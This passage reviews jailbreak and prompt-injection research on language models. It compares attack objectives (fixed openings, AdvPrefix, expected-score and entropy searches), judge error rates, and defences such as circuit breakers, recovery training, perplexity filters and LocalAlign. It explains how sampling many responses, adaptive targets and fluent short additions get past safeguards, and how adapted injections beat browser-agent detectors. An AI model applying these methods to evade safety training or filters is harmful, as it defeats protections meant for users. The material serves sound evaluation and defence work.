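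| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 6% → 37% | 12% → 54% | 1% → 4% | 0% → 4% | 2% → 12% |

Circuit breakers are an added defence. The "deeply aligned" Llama 2 is a version that Qi and colleagues trained to go back to refusing after a partly compliant opening. Taking the best score from 50 responses can hardly give a lower result than scoring a single response, and it gives the judge 50 chances to make a mistake, so some increase was inevitable.

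On Gemma, replacing GCG's fixed target with the expected score added 12 points, while drawing 50 responses added 48. On the deeply aligned Llama 2, the same replacement added only 6 points with one response but 17 with 50. A tester with a weak objective can therefore gain a lot by drawing more responses, but a better objective can still help.

Drawing more responses can also change which model looks more robust. Under GCG, Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one response and less robust with 50.

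Sampling without any attack gives the clearest measure of how much drawing more responses achieves by itself. With 1,000 responses to each original request at temperature one, Beyer and colleagues got a success rate of 71% on Llama 3.1 and 51% on Gemma. On the deeply aligned Llama 2, the same number of responses reached only 9%, compared with 37% for GCG with 50 responses. When the starting probability of success is close to zero, the tester has to improve the prompt before drawing more responses helps much.

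### Fewer refusals, but no more harmful answers

To see why sampling was so efficient, Beyer and colleagues tracked how the scores of all responses changed during each search. The scores mostly fell into separate clusters, with refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. Some harmful responses appeared very early in the search.

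For most models and attacks, the search barely changed the overall distribution of responses. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR reliably produced better prompts than the first one. PAIR draws a response at every step, so Beyer and colleagues suspected that much of its success came from these repeated draws. AutoDAN's handwritten starting prompts already worked so well against Gemma and Llama 3.1 that the search had little room to improve them.

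Even GCG mainly reduced refusals. On most models, the share of non-refusing answers that were harmful barely changed, as one would expect from a target that rewards agreement regardless of the rest of the answer. That share did change on Llama 2, which is deeply aligned.

The REINFORCE version showed nearly the same pattern, which is harder to explain because its objective scores the harmfulness of whole responses. Beyer and colleagues first attributed this to the search using a different judge from the final scoring. But they got similar results when they repeated the attack using the final judge for both, and they say the reason remains unclear. Refusals may be so common that removing them is the easiest way to raise the expected score. Whatever the reason, the advantage of scoring whole responses may come less from more harmful responses than one would expect from the objective.

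The finding doesn't extend to AdvPrefix, which was not among the five attacks and which selects openings for their follow-through.

### An objective with no target

If the tester is going to draw many responses anyway, the prompt doesn't have to make any particular response likely. It could simply make the model's responses more varied. Beyer and colleagues tested this idea with an objective based on entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible outcomes. For the first token of the response, the entropy is

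$$H = -\sum_{v \in S} p(v) \log p(v),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed tokens and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 within it. The set excludes control tokens, such as the one that ends the text. The search minimises $-H$, and so needs neither a target string nor a judge.

Suppose a model begins with "I" 98% of the time, always to refuse, and with "Here" 2% of the time. The entropy of the first token is about 0.10 nats. If a new prompt makes ten first tokens equally likely, the entropy rises to 2.30 nats. If eight of those tokens still lead to refusals and two lead to an answer, a single response will probably fail, but 50 draws would almost certainly include an answer.

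Restricting the entropy objective to the first token keeps the rest of the response coherent, whereas a high temperature flattens the probabilities at every position and soon makes the text incoherent. For Llama 3.1 without an attack, success peaked near temperature one and dropped sharply above it. Applying the objective to more tokens didn't help either, and sometimes produced incoherent text.

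Beyer and colleagues compared the entropy objective with the fixed opening in a separate GCG experiment, whose setup differed from that of the main comparison. After 250 steps, the results were:

| Model | Fixed opening, 1 response | Entropy, 1 response | Fixed opening, 50 responses | Entropy, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
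| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

The entropy objective looks like a failure with one response, but roughly matches the fixed opening with 50. With only 100 requests, the remaining differences are too small to show which is better. The entropy objective also makes faster progress. After five steps, 50 responses from Llama 3.1 gave a success rate of 64%, compared with 46% for the fixed opening. The harmful answers began more like the model's ordinary answers to harmless requests, because the search hadn't pushed the model towards a phrase it rarely uses.

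This objective doesn't favour harmful answers over harmless ones, or even compliance over refusal. Ten equally likely ways to begin a refusal would have high entropy but be useless to the tester. Beyer and colleagues present the objective as a proof of concept and suggest starting a search with it, then switching to an affirmative target. Their results still show that a search can omit the standard opening and lose little if the tester samples enough responses.

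### The average, the greedy response and the tail

Which prompt is best depends on what the tester does with the responses. The expected-score objective raises the average score. An evaluation that uses greedy decoding rewards prompts that change one response. In their first version, Beyer and colleagues define a third goal, the expected score of the worst response out of $n$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1, \dots, y_n}\Big[\max_{i} R(y_i)\Big].$$

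As an example with invented numbers, consider three prompts that ask for a limerick. Prompt A always gives a half-hearted verse that scores 0.5. Prompt B gives a refusal 90% of the time and a perfect limerick the other 10%. Prompt C gives refusals in many different wordings 80% of the time and a limerick that scores 0.9 the other 20%. That limerick is also Prompt C's greedy response.

| Prompt | Average | Greedy response | Expected best of 50 |
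|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each measure ranks a different prompt first. For a single request, however, the average and the best of 50 can conflict only when the judge gives partial scores between 0 and 1. With a yes-or-no judge, the average is $p$, the probability of a yes, and the expected best of $n$ responses is $1 - (1-p)^n$, which rises whenever $p$ does, so the same prompt maximises both.

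Over a whole set of requests, success rates with one response and with 50 can still rank attacks differently. An attack that always works on 20% of requests and never on the others has a 20% success rate in both cases. If an attack instead works 6% of the time on every request, its success rate is 6% with one response, but with 50 it gets at least one success on about 95% of requests. The entropy results on Gemma look more like the second case.

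The gap between greedy and sampled responses may matter less in practice. Across all their experiments, Beyer and colleagues found success rates of 16.4% for greedy responses and 14.1% for single random samples, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap could still be much larger for individual prompts.

For one person who asks a question once, the risk is the chance that a single response is harmful. If the system runs at temperature zero, the risk depends only on whether the greedy response is harmful. A rare failure will probably never affect that person, but it is nearly certain to occur in a service with millions of users. If one response in a million is a failure, someone who makes 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of seeing one, while a service that handles ten million requests should expect about ten. An attacker who automates the same request thousands of times faces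 odds closer to the service's than to the ordinary user's.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make this precise for prompts that differ in risk. If prompt $i$ elicits the behaviour with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ prompts gets one response is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

Jones and colleagues also track the largest $p_i$, which matters when someone can find the most dangerous prompt and reuse it. Testing can't measure these risks directly. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that an evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model handles billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the largest risk among up to 90,000, 86% of their misuse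 forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The average still matters to the operator of a large service because it determines how many failures to expect. If each failure does limited damage, halving the average halves the harm. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, the operator has to know how likely the rarest harmful responses are, and neither a greedy response nor a handful of samples will show that.

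## How far the reported success rates can be trusted

A success rate depends on which responses the tester counts, who judges them and how long the search runs. Papers differ so much on these points that the same attack on the same model can get very different scores. Zhu and colleagues, Geisler and colleagues and Xiu and colleagues all attacked Llama-3-8B:

| Attack | Zhu and colleagues | Geisler and colleagues | Xiu and colleagues |
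|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with a fixed target | 12.8% | 35% | 42% |
| GCG with AdvPrefix openings | 54.0% to 70.0% | 70% | 25% |
| GCG with the expected score (REINFORCE) | – | 73% | 27% |

The range for AdvPrefix covers one or several openings and two lengths of appended text.

The three groups disagree on which attack is best. Geisler and colleagues found that both newer objectives doubled GCG's success rate, while Xiu and colleagues found that they lowered it by 15 to 17 points. A stricter judge would normally lower all three rates, so strictness alone can't easily explain the reversal.

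### Why the same attacks score differently

The set-ups differed in almost every respect:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Geisler and colleagues | Xiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50 clearly harmful ones from AdvBench | 200 from HarmBench | 100 random ones from AdvBench |
| Search steps | 1,000 | 500 | 300 |
| Judge | their own strict one | HarmBench classifier | GPT-4o with five criteria |
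| What counts | greedy response, average of four runs | greedy response, one run | best response of the run |
| Response length | up to 512 tokens | up to 512 tokens | up to 256 tokens |

Only the judge's effect on the success rate is well established, because Zhu and colleagues scored the same attacks with four judges. When GCG generated the whole prompt with the standard opening as its target, the success rate on Llama-3 was 14.1% with their own judge, 14.5% with StrongREJECT (a published judge designed to reject empty answers), 27.8% with the HarmBench judge, and 38.0% with the judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark. These rates span nearly the whole range in the first row of the first table.

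With AdvPrefix openings, success rates ranged from 79.5% to 84.2% across the four judges. The judges agreed much more closely because fewer responses were borderline. The choice of judge therefore also affects the size of the measured improvement. The same change of target raised success more than fivefold according to the strict judge and about twofold according to JailbreakBench's. This could explain much of the difference between the fourfold gain in the AdvPrefix paper and the twofold gain that Geisler and colleagues measured.

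Chance could explain the difference between 35% and 42%, since the samples contained only 200 and 100 requests. It can't plausibly explain 12.8%.

The effect of the step limit is inferred, since nobody repeated these attacks with only the number of steps changed. A short search should reduce AdvPrefix's success rate the most, because it picks openings that lead to full answers even if the model is initially very unlikely to produce them. Xiu and colleagues cut its search from 1,000 steps to 300. But Geisler and colleagues got 70% with 500 steps, so if the limit alone explained the difference in results, most of their successes would have come after step 300.

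A short search is a less convincing explanation for REINFORCE, because in the one attack that Geisler and colleagues traced step by step, the greedy response was already harmful at step 17. Xiu and colleagues may have run a slightly different attack from Geisler and colleagues. For the settings of their REINFORCE baseline, they refer readers to a description of their own variant, which uses different responses and weights, and they don't make clear whether the baseline was that variant or the original.

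The strangest disagreement is about Vicuna, an early open model with weak safeguards. Geisler and colleagues found that plain GCG succeeded on 86% of requests to Vicuna, far more than on Llama 3. Xiu and colleagues found that it succeeded on only 27%, fewer than on Llama 3. This may be because their judge marks down incoherent text, which GCG often produces, but a problem with how they ran GCG could also explain the low rate.

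### How often judges are wrong

The 800 responses that Zhu and colleagues labelled by hand also give the best estimate of judges' error rates. All three published judges overestimated success, most of all on Gemma-2, where the true rate was about 10% but the judged rate was nearly 40%. The judges wrongly counted some incomplete and unfaithful answers as successes, but never direct refusals. The HarmBench judge agreed with the human labels on 93.5% of responses from Llama-2 but only 76.0% of those from Gemma-2, where StrongREJECT agreed on 82.5%.

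Zhu and colleagues suggest that researchers built these judges using responses from older models, which mostly either refused or gave a harmful answer. A judge that separates those two cases well may not recognise an answer that agrees to the request and then turns into a joke. If so, published success rates could become less accurate for newer models even though the judges stay the same.

The overestimate on Gemma-2 is probably a little smaller than in the rounded figures. A judge can't overstate a success rate by more than the share of responses it gets wrong, and even the HarmBench judge got only 24% wrong. Some of those disagreements with the labels are plain errors, but others come from different definitions of success, because the labels are strict and HarmBench deliberately counts clumsy attempts.

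Phrase matching, the oldest method, is even less reliable. Tan and colleagues scored the same GCG attacks by checking for refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4o. The success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% with the phrase check and 62.6% with GPT-4o, and on Llama-3.2-1B it was 68.7% and 39.9%. They dropped the phrase check for GPT-OSS-20B because the model rarely uses the standard refusal phrases in the reasoning it writes before an answer.

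An unreliable judge can also make a new method look better than it is. Tan and colleagues tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to try to escape dead ends. Success on Llama-3.2-1B rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured by the phrase check, but the difference was within the margin of error when GPT-4o was the judge.

### The protocol of *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*

The highest success rates come from Xiu and colleagues. Their attack works in rounds. In each round, it samples responses, picks the best one and searches for a few steps with the opening of that response as the target. Xiu and colleagues gave this attack and four others the same 100 AdvBench requests and 300 search steps. Averaged over Llama-3, Vicuna, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, their attack succeeded on 98.8% of requests. I-GCG, the strongest baseline in the main comparison, reached 53.2%, and REINFORCE,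 which they tested in an appendix, reached 52.5%. (Their text gives 100% for their own attack, but only Llama-3 reached that.)

GPT-4o scores every response from 1 to 5 on harmfulness $H$, relevance $R$, usefulness $U$, absence of refusal $A$ and coherence $C$. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these scores combine into

$$\Phi = 0.4\,H + 0.15\,(R + U + A + C),$$

and a response counts as a success if $\Phi$ is at least 0.6. Xiu and colleagues say that this requires a high score on all five criteria at once. In fact a high score on some criteria can make up for a low score on others, as these invented cases show:

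| Response | $H$ | $R$ | $U$ | $A$ | $C$ | $\Phi$ | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear refusal that stays on topic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | No |
| Harmful text that ignores the request | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | Yes |
| A full answer with nothing harmful in it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | Yes |

The last two cases may be rare, since a full answer to a harmful request will usually get some points for harmfulness, but the formula doesn't exclude them. One of the successes that Xiu and colleagues publish is a program presented as a simulation of a break-in, which might not meet Zhu and colleagues' standard of realism.

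A more serious concern is that GPT-4o both chooses the targets and judges success, using the same five criteria. If GPT-4o overrates a certain kind of response, the search will tend to find responses of that kind. The baselines never receive GPT-4o's ratings, so they can benefit from its mistakes only by chance. Some of Geisler and colleagues' successes with PGD depended on the judge in this way.

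The scoring rule also favours long attacks. After each round, the attack samples a new response to the current prompt and stops at the first success, and each run is scored by its best response. A long run can therefore count as a success even if its final prompt would hardly ever work again. Xiu and colleagues apply the same rule to the baselines but don't state how many responses each one produced. A baseline that generates only one response, after its last step, doesn't benefit from the rule.

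This objection matters little for Llama-3-8B. In a separate run without a round limit, the attack on that model took a median of one round and a mean of 1.93, so there were seldom more than one or two responses to choose from. The objection matters much more for GPT-OSS-20B, where the mean was 65 rounds and the longest attack took 402.

That separate run produced the headline result of 100% success on all 40 models. A search that stops only when it succeeds will reach 100% unless someone interrupts it. Xiu and colleagues accept this and treat the number of rounds as the real measurement. The median for GPT-OSS-20B was 31, so a limit of 30 rounds would have cut its success rate to about half. Tan and colleagues' 4.0% success rate for GCG on the same model came from short searches of 200 steps. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the choice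 of target.

The number of rounds an attack took is more informative than the success rate. Among the eleven models with about seven or eight billion parameters, the mean ranged from 1.59 rounds for Llama-3.1-8B to 55.35 for Gemma-7B. Attacks on MiMo-7B took a mean of 5.33 rounds against the base version and 16.90 after reinforcement learning. How a model was trained therefore seems to affect the number of rounds more than its size does. These figures still depend on when GPT-4o classified an attack as over.

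Xiu and colleagues defend their protocol by noting that they used one judge with the same settings for every method, so that no method would benefit from a different evaluator. They also compared some of the scores with their own reading of the responses and found them consistent. A third check, compressibility, doesn't require a judge. Repetitive text compresses well, and most of the baseline responses that their criteria rejected were highly compressible, which suggests that these responses really were poor.

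The defence resolves the suspicion that GPT-4o rated the baselines more harshly, but not the concern that only one attack was optimised for GPT-4o's ratings. The manual check could settle this, but Xiu and colleagues don't report how many responses they read or how often they agreed with the judge.

### What equal step counts leave unequal

A step involves different work in each attack. GCG compares 512 candidate prompts at every step. The attack of Xiu and colleagues adjusts a single prompt using its gradient, but it also samples at least 30 responses per round and has GPT-4o score them. A full search of 30 rounds requires at least 900 responses, while ordinary GCG samples none during its search.

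This inequality probably gave GCG more computation on the attacked model. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG step takes about as much computation as sampling 92 responses, so sampling 900 responses takes roughly as much as ten of GCG's 300 steps. On Llama-3, all 100 requests took 3.7 hours with the new attack and 16.1 hours with GCG. These times exaggerate the difference, because Xiu and colleagues switched off early stopping for GCG, so it always ran all 300 steps, while their own attack stopped as soon as it succeeded. However, the new attack had more feedback, since it used the model's responses and a capable judge's ratings of them.

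The common limit of 300 steps also shortened some baselines far more than others. I-GCG normally runs for 500 steps, AdvPrefix for 1,000 and COLD-Attack for 2,000, so COLD-Attack got 15% of its normal search. COLD-Attack is an earlier attack that adjusts a single prompt using its gradient, and it is the most informative baseline here because Xiu and colleagues' attack uses the same search method by default. Its 300 steps took 1.7 hours on Llama-3. At that pace, the usual 2,000 would have taken about 11 hours, still less than GCG took, so a limit on time instead of steps would have let COLD-Attack finish.

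Compared with COLD-Attack, the new attack raised success from 35% to 100% on Llama-3 and from 13% to 98% on Qwen2.5, but only from 89% to 99% on Mistral. It also varies the length of the appended text and uses a different stopping rule, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target. The new attack is probably better than the baselines, because the gaps are large and it used little computation. It is uncertain how much better it is, and how much of the gain comes from choosing targets adaptively.

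### Open models and hosted ones

All 40 models in the large run have published weights. They come from 12 families and range from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. Some are recent, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but all are much smaller than the leading hosted models. Zhu, Geisler, Beyer, Tan and their colleagues also experimented only on open models, most with fewer than ten billion parameters.

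These attacks need the model's gradients, which an outsider can't get from a hosted service. A hosted model may also have filters on its inputs and outputs, and the provider can limit or block an account that sends thousands of similar prompts. White-box success rates don't account for these obstacles. An attacker can find a text that works on an open model and try it on a hosted one, but how well that works varies greatly, as Zou and colleagues' early results on GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 showed.

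White-box results are still useful to a provider, who can run the same attacks on its own weights to see how the model behaves without the protections around it. The results also apply to open models, which anyone can attack this way, although someone with the weights has easier options, such as retraining the model to stop refusing.

### A fair test

A fair comparison would give every attack the same total compute. Beyer and colleagues count arithmetic operations, estimating about two per parameter for each token the model processes or generates, and another four when it computes gradients. The count should include selecting targets and judging responses, which limits on the number of attack steps don't cover. When the judge is a commercial model, outsiders don't know how many operations it uses, so the tester would have to report the number of calls separately.

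The attacks should also share a search algorithm, a starting text and a length limit, to isolate the effect of the target. Several runs per request would help separate real differences from luck. With 100 requests per attack and success rates near 50%, a 14-point difference could be due to chance, unless the tester compares the attacks request by request.

The judge that counts successes should differ from the one that guides the attack, and preferably be built on a different model. Reporting both judges' scores would show how much of the success depends on the first judge. The second judge can also consistently misjudge some responses, so comparing four judges, as Zhu and colleagues did, is better than replacing one judge with another.

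When the search ends, the tester should freeze the prompt and draw a new set of responses from it. The success rate shouldn't include responses that guided the search or triggered its stopping rule. Drawing fifty new responses per prompt would show how often the prompt works and whether it works at all, and would give every attack the same number of chances. If a service always uses greedy decoding, the tester should score the greedy response instead.

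People should then read a random sample of the responses without knowing which attack produced them. The sample should include responses that the judge rejected, because some of them may be successes it missed. It should also cover each model separately, because a judge's average agreement can be acceptable even when its agreement on one model is much lower. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the HarmBench judge's agreement averaged 86.6% but was 76.0% on Gemma-2.

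Finally, the test needs a control that samples responses to the original request without any attack. Beyer and colleagues ran one on Llama 3.1 8B and got a success rate of 46% with 50 responses per request, compared with 84% for GCG with their entropy objective. Sampling alone accounts for more than half of that 84%, but without the control a reader might credit all of it to the search.

The missing control matters particularly for Xiu and colleagues' results. Their attack can't start optimising until at least one of its 30 to 100 sampled responses passes a threshold for harmfulness. On Llama-3 it then usually succeeded within a round or two, after adding about three tokens to the request. The model may already have been close to complying with many of these requests. Sampling the same number of responses to the unchanged requests, with the same temperature and judge, would show how many.

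## What target choice means for defences

Researchers usually measure a defence by attacking a model with and without it and comparing the success rates. If both attacks aim at "Sure, here is", the defence can look strong just because it has made that phrase useless as a target.

In an invented example, a search makes a model start with the standard opening 80% of the time, and half of those responses contain the forbidden limerick, so the attack succeeds 40% of the time. The developer then trains the model to decline after this opening. Only one in 40 of those responses now contains a limerick, and the success rate drops to 2%. But the training hardly affects responses that start with "There once was", and a search for those words still succeeds 35% of the time. The 2% rate is accurate for attackers who keep using the standard opening, but it is little evidence of how well the model resists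 attackers who choose a different one.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which act on the model's internal states rather than concentrating on the opening of the response. These states are the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute from the text so far. Training pushes the states that go with harmful text away from what they were in the original model, so that the model becomes incoherent when it starts a harmful answer. Another part of the training preserves ordinary behaviour. In principle, the defence should work regardless of which words led the model into the harmful answer.

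In practice, the target mattered a great deal when Geisler and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers. Every attack used GCG to search for the text:

| Target or objective | Undefended | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard opening | 35% | 2% |
| Opening selected by AdvPrefix | 70% | 14% |
| Expected score, seeded with the standard opening | 73% | 23% |
| Expected score, seeded with AdvPrefix openings | 81% | 48% |
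| Expected score, seeded with earlier harmful responses | – | 50% (subset) |

The defence lowered the success rate in every row that has both figures. It cut success by a factor of about 17 with the standard opening, but by a factor of less than two with the strongest objective. The 14% success rate may also be too low, because AdvPrefix selected those openings for the undefended model.

The first four rows appear to cover all 200 standard HarmBench requests. The last row covers only requests for which an attack on the undefended model had already succeeded, since the search starts from the harmful response that attack produced. These requests are probably easier, and there were about 70 or 146 of them, depending on which earlier attack supplied the responses. If all the other requests counted as failures, the 50% would become roughly 18% or 37%. The abstract compares this 50% with the 2%,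 but the 48% is the fairer figure to compare with the 2% because it includes the harder requests.

Geisler and colleagues also warn that the defended model often starts to stutter late in its responses, so some successful attacks may be of little use to an attacker. Beyer and colleagues report much lower success rates against the same defence, perhaps partly because their judge was stricter about broken text.

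Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, had earlier reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers by directly changing the numbers that represent the input tokens instead of searching for text. This attack requires access to the model's weights, because such an input can't be typed into a chat window. The result suggests that circuit breakers make harmful answers harder to get without removing the model's ability to give them.

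### Recovering after a bad opening

Another approach is to teach the model to turn back. The developer takes a request $x$, writes the beginning $h$ of a harmful answer to it, and trains the model to continue with a refusal $r$. Over a collection $D$ of such examples, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recover}} = -\sum_{(x,h,r) \in D} \log p(r \mid x \oplus h).$$

The training covers only the beginnings in $D$. A safety-trained model almost never produces a harmful answer in ordinary sampling, so, as Zhu and colleagues point out, developers have to construct these beginnings. The obvious choices are phrases from published attacks.

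The newer models that Zhu and colleagues attacked behaved as if they had had such training, but they abandoned the requested answer much less often after unfamiliar openings than after the standard one. When GCG wrote the whole prompt and aimed at the standard opening, 35.5% of Llama-3's responses were incomplete, usually because the model said the phrase and then stopped or declined. With selected openings, only 2.3% were incomplete. With AutoDAN as the search algorithm, the share fell from 28.3% to zero. Gemma-2 more often changed the subject, and its share of unfaithful answers with GCG fell from 81.9% to 36.9%.

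It is only a guess that these models had recovery training. If they did, the results show that a tester can find openings that defeat it, which should worry defenders because attackers can search for such openings too. The results don't show that a typical unfamiliar opening would defeat recovery training, because AdvPrefix deliberately selects openings from which the model fails to recover.

The "deeply aligned" Llama 2 had documented recovery training, but Beyer and colleagues still often broke it by sampling 50 responses per request. Their GCG attack targeted the standard kind of opening, so this shows only that an attacker can overcome recovery training, not that unfamiliar openings are the reason the attack succeeded.

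Zhu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on openings selected for each model, though they didn't test this. An attacker could run the same selection on the retrained model and find new openings, so a developer would have to repeat the selection too.

### Filters that look for odd text

Some defences screen or alter the prompt instead of changing the model. A perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. Paraphrasing has another model reword the prompt before the protected model receives it. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and returns a response that agrees with the majority. All three exploit the text GCG appends, which usually looks like gibberish and stops working if a few characters change.

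Xiu and colleagues tested these defences on Llama-3. The defences stopped nearly all attacks with preset targets, although one such attack, which also optimises for fluent wording, sometimes got past the perplexity filter. The attack with adaptive targets still succeeded on most requests under the perplexity filter and on almost all under the other two defences.

The perplexity of a prompt with $T$ tokens is

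$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

Take a 15-token request in which each token has probability 0.1, which gives a perplexity of 10. Adding 20 gibberish tokens with probability 0.0001 each would raise the perplexity to about 520, which any sensible threshold would catch. Adding three ordinary words with probability 0.05 each would raise it only to about 11, and a threshold low enough to reject that prompt would also reject many innocent ones. Ordinary words also keep their meaning when another model rewords them, and usually when a few letters are changed.

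The adaptive target only partly explains this. The attack also rewarded fluent text, and it started with a few added tokens and used more only when needed, whereas the other attacks always added 20. A target close to what the model would generate anyway probably makes a short addition sufficient. When a request needed hardly any addition, there was no unusual text for a filter to detect.

### Prompt injection and nearby wrong answers

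In a jailbreak, the person who writes the prompt wants the forbidden answer. In a prompt injection, the user is innocent, and the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for that user, such as a web page or an email. The attacker may want one exact action, such as having the model recommend product 3 instead of product 1. A preset target string makes sense here because it can be the outcome the attacker wants, as with the harmful strings in AdvBench.

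The developer, however, doesn't know which action a future attacker will want. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LocalAlign* that existing defences train on too few wrong responses, and that those responses are too easy to reject. Their main example is Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the correct response over the one an injected command asks for. In one training example, the user asks whether a forecast is sunny, the correct response is "True", and the injected command asks for a multiplication whose answer is 98. A model can learn to reject a number where a true-or-false answer belongs and still follow an injected command that makes it answer "False".

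LocalAlign generates the second kind of example. It starts from a model that already has some training against injections. A language model writes a new command that fits the same data and the same kind of task but calls for a different answer. The partly trained model is given only this command, and its answer becomes the wrong response $y_w$. The command is then inserted into the data, and training teaches the model to prefer the correct response $y_c$ over $y_w$.

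The examples for which the wrong response is a serious competitor get the most weight. LocalAlign measures this by the margin

$$m = \log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_w \mid x),$$

and sets the strength of the training signal to

$$\beta = 0.1 \exp\Big(\tanh\frac{\mu - m}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the margins in the current batch. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation 4, an example with a margin of 6 gets a strength of about 0.21 and one with a margin of 14 gets about 0.05. The hyperbolic tangent keeps extreme examples from dominating.

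Searching for the strongest injected text with GCG during training would be more thorough, but Gong and colleagues estimate that it would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, compared with about five for ordinary fine-tuning. Their shortcut assumes that a model's most likely wrong responses are those close to the correct one. The direct evidence for this is weak, with a correlation of only −0.22 between distance and the log-probability of the wrong response over 6,133 examples.

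Their ablation is more convincing. The table gives the success rate of the best of several handwritten attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The third column keeps the rest of LocalAlign but goes back to the fixed training targets:

| Test | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign, fixed targets | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 44.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Qasper (questions about research papers) | 45.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% |
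| InjecAgent (agents that use tools) | 13.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% |

GCG failed against both LocalAlign and Meta-SecAlign, but that test used one fixed target, a word unrelated to the user's task. Gong and colleagues argue that such distant targets are the easy case for a defence. An attacker model trained on the defended model's responses did much better, succeeding on 65.0% of tests with Meta-SecAlign and 25.5% with LocalAlign, averaged over HotpotQA and Qasper.

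Gong and colleagues report that general ability fell by at most about two points, but they measure this against Meta-SecAlign. Compared with the undefended model, Llama 3.1's score on an instruction-following test fell from 80.3% to 73.9%, and Qwen3's score on a hard knowledge test fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Several other scores barely changed, and one rose.

### Replayed and adapted injections

Defences against prompt injection can also look strong when testers only replay known attacks. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) published a set of 38,675 web pages with injections, most of them found on live websites, and tried these injections on seven browser agents, with 1,024 tasks for each. Replayed word for word, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks across the agents. When other models could revise a failed injection after seeing the agent's response,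 for up to 64 attempts in total, the success rates rose to between 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 95.41% for Kimi K2.

This attack adapts its own text rather than a target string. The attacker's goal stays the same, and the attack doesn't compute the likelihood of any response. The result therefore supports testing defences with attacks that respond to them, but it doesn't show which target string a likelihood search should use.

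Part of the gap also comes from the number of attempts, since the replayed injection got one and the adapted attack got 64. For GPT-5.5, success rose from 0.49% to 65.23%. Even if every task had the same 0.49% chance on each try, 64 independent replays would succeed on only about 27% of tasks, so the revisions must have helped a great deal. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, well above the adapted attack's 30.66%, so it can't separate the effect of the revisions from that of the extra attempts. Replaying each original injection 64 times would have separated them.

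Exact actions were harder to obtain than wrong answers. The adapted attack succeeded on 7.90% of tasks for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5 when the attacker's goal required a change outside the conversation, such as to files or messages. When the goal required only a change to the answer, the attack succeeded on 40.57% of tasks for Sonnet 5 and 81.43% for GPT-5.5.

Chen and colleagues then put a detector in front of one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but against adapted injections it lowered the attack success rate only from 93.55% to 84.18%. It also raised the attacker's average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, which would matter more if the service limited repeated attempts.

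### What to train on, test and report

A developer who trains on bad responses should take them from the current model and collect new ones after each round of training, because the responses that are easiest to reach will have changed. The developer should also keep some openings and requests out of the training data to test whether the defence generalises to them. The data also need harmless answers that begin in the same way as the bad ones. Many good answers begin with "Here is", and a model that learns to avoid that opening will refuse harmless requests, such as a request for a recipe. The original circuit-breaker experiments showed a related trade-off, since removing the part of the training that preserved refusals made the model relatively more robust but less capable.

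The standard opening is still worth running in tests for comparison with older results. If its success rate is low, the tester should select new openings for the defended model and try an expected-score search seeded with harmful responses from the undefended model. If the product has an input filter, the tester should apply it to attacks during the search, not just afterwards.

A report on a defence should give each attack's success rate with and without the defence, using the same requests and number of attempts. It should also compare the model's general ability with and without the defence, and give the rate at which the defended system refuses or fails at harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged 6.93% of clean pages and lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

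When attacks are rare, a detector with these error rates would raise mostly false alarms. If one page in a thousand contained an injection, then out of 100,000 pages the detector would catch about 95 of the 100 injected ones but also block more than 6,900 clean ones, making nearly 99% of its alarms false.

Less sensitive detectors raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. In the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% of clean pages in HTML form, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 4%. Their overall scores imply that Astra caught about 97% of the injected pages and Opus about 80%. The less sensitive detector may well be better for an agent that can only summarise news articles. An agent that can send email from its user's account probably needs the more sensitive one, or a rule that it must ask the user before sending.
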